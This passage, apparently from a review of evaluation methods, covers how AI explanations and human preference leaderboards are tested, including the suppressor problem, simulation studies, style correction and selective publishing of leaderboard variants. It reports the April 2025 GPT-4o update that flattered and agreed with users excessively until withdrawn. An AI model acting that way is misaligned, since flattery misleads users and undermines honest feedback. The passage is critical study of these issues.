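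These checks are evidence that a model can stand in for human raters of features, but they don't show that anyone can use the labels, for instance to find out why a model gave a harmful answer. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for image models that compares features with concepts people have already marked in the images, and tests the match on pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. This method doesn't test whether people can use the features either.

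### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model computes its output, and useful if someone does a task better with it. A printout of every number in a neural network is faithful but useless to almost everyone. An unfaithful explanation, such as a reason made up after the answer, may still help users predict the model's answers if it usually leads to the same output as the real computation.

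The most common test of faithfulness removes or scrambles a feature that the explanation marks as important, and checks whether the model's accuracy drops. Haufe and colleagues show how a misleading explanation can pass this test. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A reading that is high for a 30-year-old may be normal for a 70-year-old, so the model predicts the disease more accurately if it also uses the patient's age. Removing age lowers the model's accuracy, so an explanation that marks age as important passes the test. A doctor who reads this explanation may wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease.

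Statisticians call a variable like age in this example a suppressor. It carries no information about the disease, but it lets the model remove irrelevant variation from a variable that does. According to Haufe and colleagues, many popular explanation methods, including SHAP and the similar method LIME, give importance to suppressors. Simple models have the same problem, because a linear model can give a large weight to a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the outcome. They call this the statistical association property.

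### Ratings and intruder tests

People's ratings of how clear an explanation is can be a poor guide to whether it helps them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's behaviour on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with the tabular data, and a method that compares each case with a typical example helped people predict the effect of changes to the input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

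Researchers can give participants a task with a right answer instead of relying on opinions. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) did this for topic models, which group the words in a collection of documents into "topics". Until then, researchers had mostly judged these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents, and had assumed that the topics made sense to people.

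Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words in a topic, added an improbable one and asked people to find the intruder. Each topic's score was the share of people who found it. Most people can pick out "apple" from a list of farm animals and pets. If the topic makes no sense, they have to guess and find the intruder about one time in six. In a related test, participants read the beginning of a document and picked the one topic out of four that did not belong to it.

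Chang and colleagues compared three topic models, and the one that usually predicted new documents best had the least coherent topics in the word test. This was an early sign that a model with a better statistical fit can be less interpretable. Some of the difference may come from the test itself, though. They note that this model finds topics that resemble one another, so the intruder word may sometimes have come from a closely related topic and been harder to spot.

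### Predicting what a model will do

Forward simulation asks more of people than spotting a word that doesn't fit, because they have to anticipate the model's output. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is

simulation error = the distance between the participant's guess and the model's prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four pre-registered experiments with a total of 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw a linear model with two or eight variables, with its coefficients (the amount each variable added to the price) either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. The two-variable and eight-variable models gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment, so any difference between the four groups had to come from the presentation.

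For each apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-variable model with its coefficients guessed the predictions most accurately. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-variable model without its coefficients, even though the model was more accurate than the participants and following it would have improved their estimates.

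The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct these mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted participants from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they pointed out to some participants that the apartments were unusual, and in that group the difference between people with and without the coefficients essentially disappeared.

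That result supports their explanation and suggests an easy remedy, which is for a display that shows how a model works to also flag cases unlike the ones it usually handles. The evidence comes from lay people and very few unusual apartments, so transparency won't necessarily distract professionals from errors in their own field. But the experiments show that people can become worse at correcting a model even as they get better at predicting it.

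### Self-explanations and altered questions

Language models can explain their answers, either by writing out their reasoning beforehand or by justifying the answer afterwards. A reader can't easily check these explanations against the model's computation, so researchers often test whether they help people predict the model's answers. Forward simulation is too easy a test, because the explanation usually reveals the answer. As *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) explains, counterfactual simulation avoids this problem by showing people the original question, answer and explanation, then asking them to predict the model's answer to a changed question.

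Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave this task to 28 volunteers. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a changed version might ask about a sports car instead. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers without its explanations in one phase and with them in another.

Accuracy rose 2 points, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The human data hardly support the abstract's claim that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people and for language models acting as judges. Even if each phase had 700 independent predictions, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy would run from −3 to 7 points. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may also have contributed. The rise in confidence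 is clearer, and since accuracy barely moved, it suggests that the explanations made people feel they understood GPT-4 better than they did.

The kind of change made to the question affected people's scores more than the explanation did. When the changed question only replaced "all" with "some" or made a similar adjustment, people scored 82% without an explanation, often by predicting that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, they scored 36%, which is worse than guessing. Researchers who use this test should therefore report the score from always predicting the original answer, and include enough questions where the change alters the model's answer.

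The volunteers' written reasons show when explanations helped. People predicted GPT-4's answers well if it had stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. If the change affected something the explanation never mentioned, they had no basis for a prediction. Some explanations misled people with a persuasive detail. One person read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than certain other jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous, although the explanation gave little basis for that prediction.

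The method also has to change when the output is longer than yes or no. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), people judged whether each claim in an explanation allowed a prediction about the output for a changed input, and whether that prediction came true, so an explanation could get partial credit. Because a model wrote the changed inputs after reading the explanation, the test covers situations the explanation addresses but may miss important ones it leaves out.

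Much of the recent work replaces the human with a model. Hong and Roth's model judges gained between 15 and 32 points on average, far more than the volunteers. The judges could decline to guess, so some of that gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, ordinary self-explanations gave five model simulators no uplift. Training a model to explain itself helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because its explanations contained confident predictions that were often wrong. We can't infer from either result how people would have done with the same explanations.

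### Catching errors in displayed reasoning

Many language models now show their reasoning to users, who might read it to check an answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they sometimes or often reviewed a model's reasoning. The researchers recruited them for their experience, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 800 crowd workers would find errors in a model's reasoning. Each worker saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some chains of reasoning were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with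 the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The row for sound reasoning is an essential baseline, because 15.5% of workers reported an error where there was none. Missing steps raised the share reporting an error by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for contradictions. Some workers may have noticed the gap but considered the missing step too obvious to write down. Missing steps were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six models, although GPT-5.2, one of the six, classified the errors and people checked only a subset.

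People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed one gave much lower ratings. The study assigned errors at random but didn't control who noticed them, so it isn't clear whether noticing an error lowered the ratings. Someone who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for a flaw.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Workers reported errors in 50.4% of cases when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "clearly". The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these figures seem to include sound reasoning, because they average about 46%, while the rate for the three kinds of flawed reasoning averages 58%. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as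 correct reports. Researchers can separate the two by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate for each tone.

The study can't show whether displaying reasoning helps users, because every participant saw some reasoning. Testing this would require a group who saw only the verdict, and tasks that have right and wrong verdicts, which many moral questions don't. Asking people directly whether the reasoning contains an error also prompts them to look for one, so ordinary users probably notice fewer errors.

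### Deciding with the help of explanations

The tests described so far direct people's attention to the model. In real work, people focus on their own task and can ignore the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) investigated whether this difference changes which explanation looks better.

The researchers showed crowd workers 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. They had written the AI's answers so that 75% were correct. Example-based explanations showed four pictures of meals the AI classed as similar, while rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw both kinds, each for 12 meals, in random order.

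In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: people who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
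| Real task: people who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the example-based AI when they had to predict what it would do and the rule-based AI when they had to make decisions. But when making decisions, they recovered from the AI's mistakes more often with examples than with rules (p = 0.01). Pictures may make some errors easy to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example pictures showed the wrong food. A designer who chose the explanation users preferred for making decisions would have left them worse at catching the AI's errors.

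People who saw explanations made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations and 46% for people with no AI. The uplift over people with no AI was 28 points, but the complementarity effect was about −1 point because the AI alone scored 75%. People recovered from errors better with examples, but not by enough for the team to beat the AI.

#### Why the two tasks gave different results

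Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention, because people avoid mental effort when they can. In the proxy task, participants have to read the explanation to predict the AI, so they prefer the kind that is easier to understand. They did rate the rule-based explanations as more demanding in that task. In the real task, people can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. They may even take a list of ingredients as a sign of competence.

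A further study gives this account weak support. Eleven people did the real task in person while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the example-based explanations, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use software, changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal. But even if people had no preference, at least eight out of eleven would choose the examples about one time in nine.

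*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found a similar lack of engagement with a system designed to encourage it. Participants estimated how likely four people were to earn more than the median income. One group received no recommendation but could click to see evidence for and against a high income. This group made no better decisions and engaged only superficially with the evidence, despite a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. An earlier study by Le and colleagues found that such evidence improved decisions about house prices. That study showed some evidence on the screen from the start, which may have made it harder to ignore, although the tasks also differed.

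#### How far the result goes

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is strong evidence that preferences can depend on the task, but weaker evidence that predicting a model's output is a bad test of explanations. Overall accuracy did not differ between the two kinds of explanation on either task. The tasks gave different results for cases where the AI was wrong, but each person saw only three such cases with each kind of explanation.

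The proxy task was also a poor measure of what participants learned from the explanations, because they could have scored higher by ignoring them. Participants knew the true answer, and the AI was right about 75% of the time, so always predicting that the AI would give the true answer would have scored about 75%. Participants scored 64%.

The benefit of explanations over recommendations alone is less certain than it looks, because only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations. The reported p-value of 0.02 also appears to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Different people did the proxy and real tasks, for different pay, and the AI and its errors were artificial. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Repeating the experiments with other tasks and kinds of explanation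 would show how often preferences and performance diverge.

A researcher repeating the comparison needs a group that gets recommendations without explanations, and enough AI errors to score those cases separately. Participants should not be told to study the explanations. If the product will show explanations only on request, the study should do the same and record how often people open them.

### Whether formal criteria should come first

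Haufe and colleagues think that researchers should define a correct explanation before inventing methods to produce one. Developers usually invent an algorithm first and then show that it highlights sensible features in a few examples, without ever defining what would make an explanation correct. Haufe and colleagues would begin by asking users what they need to know, and turn each need into a formal problem with a definite solution. Developers would then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data in which they had planted the right answer. They would work on robustness and presentation last.

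They also doubt that human judgement can validate an explanation. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it sounds plausible. They cite studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI, and take these results as a sign that human biases interfere with objective evaluation.

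The argument is convincing against ratings, since an expert can't confirm a pattern she doesn't know. It is less convincing against tests of performance, in which the researcher knows the right answer and scores what people do. If explanations don't improve people's decisions, human biases may well be the reason, but the explanations still have to work for people with those biases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that user behaviour, rather than what appeals to the modeller, should define what counts as interpretable. Their own experiments are the best support for this. The coefficients on the screen described the model's calculation exactly, so a check of their accuracy would have found no fault, yet people who saw them corrected fewer of the model's mistakes.

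Tests of performance can miss false beliefs that people form while using a model. In the blood pressure example, a doctor could diagnose patients well with the model's help and still wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in old age. She might later give patients bad advice because of this. Researchers can look for such beliefs by asking participants afterwards what they have learned about the disease, but only if the researchers know the truth, as they would with artificial data.

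Which kind of test matters more depends on what the explanation is for. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model treats sex as evidence of ability or uses it only to remove irrelevant variation from another measure. The regulator then needs a method that can distinguish the two on data with a known answer, and users' satisfaction or success with a method can't show that it does. A hospital choosing between two ways of displaying the same model's advice learns more from testing both with its doctors, including on some cases where the model is wrong.

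## Collecting and interpreting preference ratings

Asking people which of two responses they prefer is much cheaper than testing what they can do with each. Developers use these preferences to train language models, and public leaderboards rank models by them. Preferences directly measure what people like, but they are only a proxy for what helps them. How good a proxy they are depends largely on whether people can tell, when they choose, which response will help them more.

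### Collecting the ratings

The researcher first has to choose the prompts, because people may prefer one model for jokes and another for tax questions. The best prompts are ones the intended users actually write. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, collects comparisons inside a chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that only 12.4% of the prompts involved coding and 4.0% reasoning, so a software company would learn little about coding assistants from the overall ranking. Repeated prompts can also distort a ranking. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) runs the best-known public leaderboard of this kind, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that limiting copies of the most common prompts removes around 10% of votes.

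Raters can score each response separately, for example from 0 to 4, or make a pairwise choice between two responses to the same prompt. Separate scores show whether a response is good, but one person's 3 may be another person's 2. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because each rater applies the same standard to both responses. However, a model can win every comparison against poor models and still be poor. Scale AI therefore lets raters answer "both good" or "both bad" instead of picking one response.

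The person who wrote a prompt usually knows best what they wanted from it. For videos, Arena used to count votes from people who had not written the prompt, but since March 2026 only the prompt's author can vote. Authors are worse judges when they can't check the answer, as with most medical questions, so the researcher also needs experts in those cases. Raters who are asked which response is "better" may weigh accuracy, tone and length however they like, so a researcher who wants a judgement of accuracy has to ask for one and say whether raters may look things up.

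Raters should not know which model wrote which response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the person cast it before seeing the models' names. Arena also discards conversations in which users ask a model to identify itself (less than 4% of votes). The order of the responses should be random, because people may favour one position. Arena found in 2026 that voters in one type of comparison favoured the response on the left, and now estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores.

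Finally, the researcher has to decide whether people will judge one response or a whole conversation. A single response is quick to judge, but it can't show whether a model remembers what the user said or asks useful questions. Whole conversations are more realistic but harder to compare, because they diverge as the user reacts to each model.

Scale AI occasionally interrupts an ordinary conversation to show the current model's next response beside another model's, then continues with the winner. Users can decline a comparison only before they see the responses, so they can't skip just the difficult choices. The current model may have an advantage because it wrote the earlier messages, and Scale AI's analysis adjusts for this. Arena found a similar advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier messages.

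### From votes to scores

Most preference leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that

odds that A beats B = strength of A ÷ strength of B.

If people prefer A in 60% of comparisons, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which

A's lead over B = 400 × log₁₀(odds).

Odds of 1.5 correspond to a lead of about 70 points. Only the differences between leaderboard scores are meaningful, so adding the same constant to every score does not affect the comparison.

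| Win rate | Odds | Lead in Elo points | Votes needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 70 | 200 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 191 | 30 |

The last column assumes 80% power and the usual 5% threshold. For a win rate of 52%, the calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.52 − 0.50)² = 4,900.

The votes have to be independent, so the researcher needs more of them if a few enthusiasts cast most of the votes.

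In practice, software estimates all the strengths together with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Arena's post on an extended version of the model describes multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. The right multiplier depends on which logarithm the software uses, so an analyst has to check. Ordinary logistic regression uses natural logarithms, for which the multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 174. Multiplying by 400 would turn a 60% win rate into a lead of 162 points instead of 70.

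The model can compare AI systems that raters never compared directly. If A beats B with odds of 1.5 and B beats C with odds of 1.5, it predicts that A will beat C with odds of 2.25, a win rate of 69%. This assumes that a single strength score is enough to describe each system. If A beats B on coding prompts while C beats A on creative writing, the prediction may be badly wrong, so it is worth checking predicted win rates against the results for pairs that raters did compare.

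How ties are counted also affects the result. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons, A wins 45, B wins 25 and 30 are ties. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each side, which would give A a score of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties would give A 45/70 = 64% and a lead of 102 points. Either method can rank models, but scores from the two methods aren't comparable. Neither method shows whether the ties were between two good responses or two bad ones.

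### What people were told about the model

When participants are told a model's name, their ratings may reflect its reputation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 US crowd workers and six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family, sorted into bottom, middle and top tiers. Before using a model, each participant saw a page with a model's name, release year and ratings for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they would use. For another third (the "oversold" group), it described a better model from the same family, and for the rest (the "undersold" group), it described a worse one.

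Everyone then did three tasks with their model. They tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a 5-point scale and its intelligence on a 7-point scale, before and after the tasks. After each task, they said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. GPT-5 scored the finished work.

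Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 and the undersold group at 4.79, so the descriptions worked as intended. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of the work rose with the model's actual tier, by 0.44 standard deviations per step (p = 0.0006). Each step in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised quality by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.276).

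Morabito and colleagues then looked for predictors of the change in each person's impression. In the table, a coefficient of 0.47 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their impression by 0.47 standard deviations more.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
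| Growth in confidence at working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The researchers conclude that users are "still rating the pitch, not the product". Neither of the two coefficients for the quality of the work is significant, but the other four are (p < 0.001).

The experiment assigned descriptions at random, so it is good evidence that a description can affect ratings even after people have used a model. The conclusion about quality is less secure, because someone who is told they have a top model and then gets excellent results has no reason to change their mind. Their final rating could be accurate even though it didn't change. A more informative test would be whether the real model or the described one better predicts the final ratings.

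"Expectations met" and the change in impression are both the same person's opinions of the same model, so the link between them is partly unsurprising. Someone who says that the model exceeded their expectations is nearly saying that they now think better of it. This is less of a problem for confidence, which concerns the user's own ability, but a good mood could raise both the confidence and impression ratings.

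The quality scores were noisy too. GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with one another. This noise makes a real relationship between quality and impressions look weaker than it is, but the scores were still precise enough to detect the differences between tiers.

The results also don't rule out an effect of descriptions on the work. The coefficient of 0.14 has a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.39, and the upper end is nearly as large as the effect of a better model. The descriptions did change how people worked on the initials task, where oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's own wording. That task always came last and was the most open-ended, so the design can't show whether its order or its open-endedness was responsible.

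Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the data behind public leaderboards. But their participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, whereas Arena counts only votes cast while the models' names are hidden. Hiding names removes much of the problem, although voters may recognise a model from its style. The result applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings that people give inside a product. A company that has to name the model can first ask people what they expect of it and report their answers alongside the ratings.

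### Support that people can't distinguish

Even without names, people may miss a difference that matters. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people describing their troubles. It answered each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. They then measured three behaviours in the replies: soothing the writer, offering another way of seeing the situation (reframing), and agreeing with the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame (endorsement).

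Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. For example, the share of replies that agreed with the writer's interpretation of events was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist. Endorsement may be right when someone has been treated unfairly, but it may also reinforce a mistaken view of a quarrel.

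Chi and colleagues showed 94 US adults one post each, with the default, friend and therapist replies in random order. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness rating was 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The estimated difference between the friend and therapist was 0.10, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27. This interval was within the equivalence test's preset limit of 0.5 points, so the two counted as equivalent.

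Raters also looked for each behaviour directly. A majority of them noticed endorsement in 18 (60%) of the 30 cases where two clinically trained annotators agreed it was present. They rarely reported it where the annotators agreed it was absent. With only 30 cases, the margin of error is wide (42% to 75%), and the two annotators often disagreed about endorsement.

The similar ratings are weaker evidence that raters are insensitive to endorsement than they appear. If an endorsement changed a rating by a full point, a difference of 13 percentage points in how often it occurs would move the average by only 0.13. The study could therefore find the personas equivalent even if raters reacted strongly to endorsement. The rated sample included extra replies with high endorsement, so the difference in frequency may have been larger there. Comparing the ratings of replies with and without endorsement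 would be a better test.

The participants also judged replies to someone else's troubles, and nobody measured whether endorsement left the writers better or worse off. The study does establish that a developer can't use average helpfulness ratings to check how often a model endorses its users' views, and needs to look for that behaviour directly.

### Length and style

Raters can judge a response's length much faster than its correctness. In Scale AI's data, a response that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the remaining 13% were ties and each counted as half a win, the longer response would lead by about 177 rating points. The first and last models on Scale AI's leaderboard were only 120 points apart. These figures may overstate the effect of length itself, because better models may also write longer responses.

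Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the usual correction. They add style to the regression as though it were another competitor:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × (difference in style).

The regression estimates c from all the comparisons together. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and A's responses are usually longer. If the regression estimates that the typical difference in length is worth 50 points, A's corrected lead is 20 points, and it would win about 53% of comparisons at equal length. The method depends on each model's responses varying in length. If A's responses were always longer by the same amount, the regression could not separate A's strength from the effect of length.

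Li and colleagues divided the difference in length by the total length of both responses, since 20 extra tokens matter more in a response of 40 than in one of 520. They also corrected for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On Scale AI's leaderboard, a similar correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

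Other features can also affect ratings. Scale AI found that people preferred responses that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, lost votes because they often returned unformatted text. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the correction to emojis and to how positive or negative a response sounds.

Votes on ordinary websites show a similar pattern. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Among answers to the same question, those with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable phrasing. Explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

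A score corrected for style still measures preference, and the correction can remove real differences in quality. A longer response may have won because it included a necessary step. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials. A researcher could, for example, produce long and short versions of an answer with the same facts and randomly choose which one each rater sees. The size of the correction also varies between tasks. Arena found that style had different effects on its search leaderboard and stopped applying the ordinary correction there while it studied them.

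Leaderboards should publish scores both with and without the correction. A company that pays for every token, or whose users read on a phone, may care more about the corrected score. If people will read the responses exactly as the model writes them, the uncorrected score better predicts what they will like.

### Flattery

People also tend to like responses that agree with or praise them. Training a model on their ratings can therefore make it more flattering, even if no developer intends this. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users so excessively that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and thought this had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check.

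OpenAI tested the update before release. The users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. More votes would not have revealed the problem, because the votes accurately recorded what people liked, but a test designed to detect flattery might have. For example, a researcher can ask a model to judge the same essay twice, saying once that the user wrote it and once that a stranger did, and compare the verdicts.

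The method used to correct for length is hard to apply to flattery, because a program can count tokens but can't tell whether praise was deserved without judging the work. Someone who asks for feedback on a good business plan should hear that it is good, but a correction for positive language would penalise that honest praise along with flattery.

### Disagreement between raters

Raters may disagree because some were careless, because the responses are hard to tell apart, or because people want different things. Collecting more votes helps only with the first two. In the study by Chi and colleagues, individual raters agreed poorly about all three behaviours. Agreement was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance.

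When groups want different things, the overall winner depends on how many voters come from each group. Suppose 70% of voters are under 40 and prefer model A 60% of the time, while the rest are over 40 and prefer model B 70% of the time. A's share of the vote is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. The models look almost equal, though each age group has a clear preference. If half the voters were over 40, A's share would be 45% and B would win.

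Users of public leaderboards don't represent the general population. Scale AI reports that its users have a median age of 31, 88.6% have a college degree and only 7.4% are 55 or older. If older users voted as often as the others, they would cast about 360 of 4,900 votes, which is only enough to detect a preference among older people of about 57% or more. A hospital with mostly elderly patients therefore can't assume that its patients would choose the leaderboard's winner.

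Researchers can recruit raters in set proportions by age, education, country or whatever else is likely to matter, and calculate a separate score for each group. They can then calculate an overall score by weighting the groups to match the intended users. Weighting can't make up for having very few raters in a group, because it magnifies their errors along with their opinions. To separate real disagreement from noise, several people from each group should rate the same responses. If a difference between groups is real, people will agree more often with others in their own group than with people outside it.

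### Testing many variants and publishing one

A leaderboard ranking can bring publicity and customers, so developers have reason to optimise for it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million comparisons from the leaderboard then called Chatbot Arena. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The conference version of the paper adds that the one model Meta made public after those tests entered the leaderboard in second place.

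The highest of many noisy scores is inflated even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 versions, the spurious gain averages about two standard errors. When models are closely matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Elo points. With 1,000 votes each, the win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 Elo points, so the top-scoring of 27 identical models would appear about 22 points better than it is. With 3,000 votes each, the spurious gain would be about 13 points.

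A gain of 13 to 22 points can move a model up several places, though it wouldn't make a weak model look like the best. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. With standard errors of about 11 points, two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average, so publishing only the higher score is misleading.

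The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Arena's estimate is close to the gain calculated above for equally good versions. If the versions differ in quality, the total gain is larger, but part of it comes from finding a better model. Arena considers that part a benefit of testing, which is correct as long as the developer then releases the same model to the public.

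Meta's first Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was not the version that people could download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the downloadable version.

Singh and colleagues also complained about access to data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, which developers can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, judges the responses to that benchmark's 500 prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data help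 with prompts like Arena's, but it doesn't show how many human votes a developer would gain.

Both sides have conflicts of interest. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

#### What has changed since

Arena has adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. In July 2025, it began giving more weight to comparisons between models that rarely appear. Since September 2025, it has filtered out people with abnormal voting patterns and marked the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes a list of retired models. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that offers early access to a model on Arena to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

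Arena has not adopted the two most important recommendations, which were to limit the number of private versions and to publish every score. Developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version they don't want to release.

New votes reduce the resulting bias, as Arena says, because they come after the developer has made its choice. But the bias fades slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. A model with a spurious gain of 13 points from 3,000 votes would still have about half of that gain after 3,000 more. Calculating the public score from new votes alone would remove the bias at once.

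In June 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or have to try again. These signals come closer to what people do with the results, but they are still proxies and, like the acceptance rates in the RealHumanEval study, need checking against what users achieve.

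### How certain first place is

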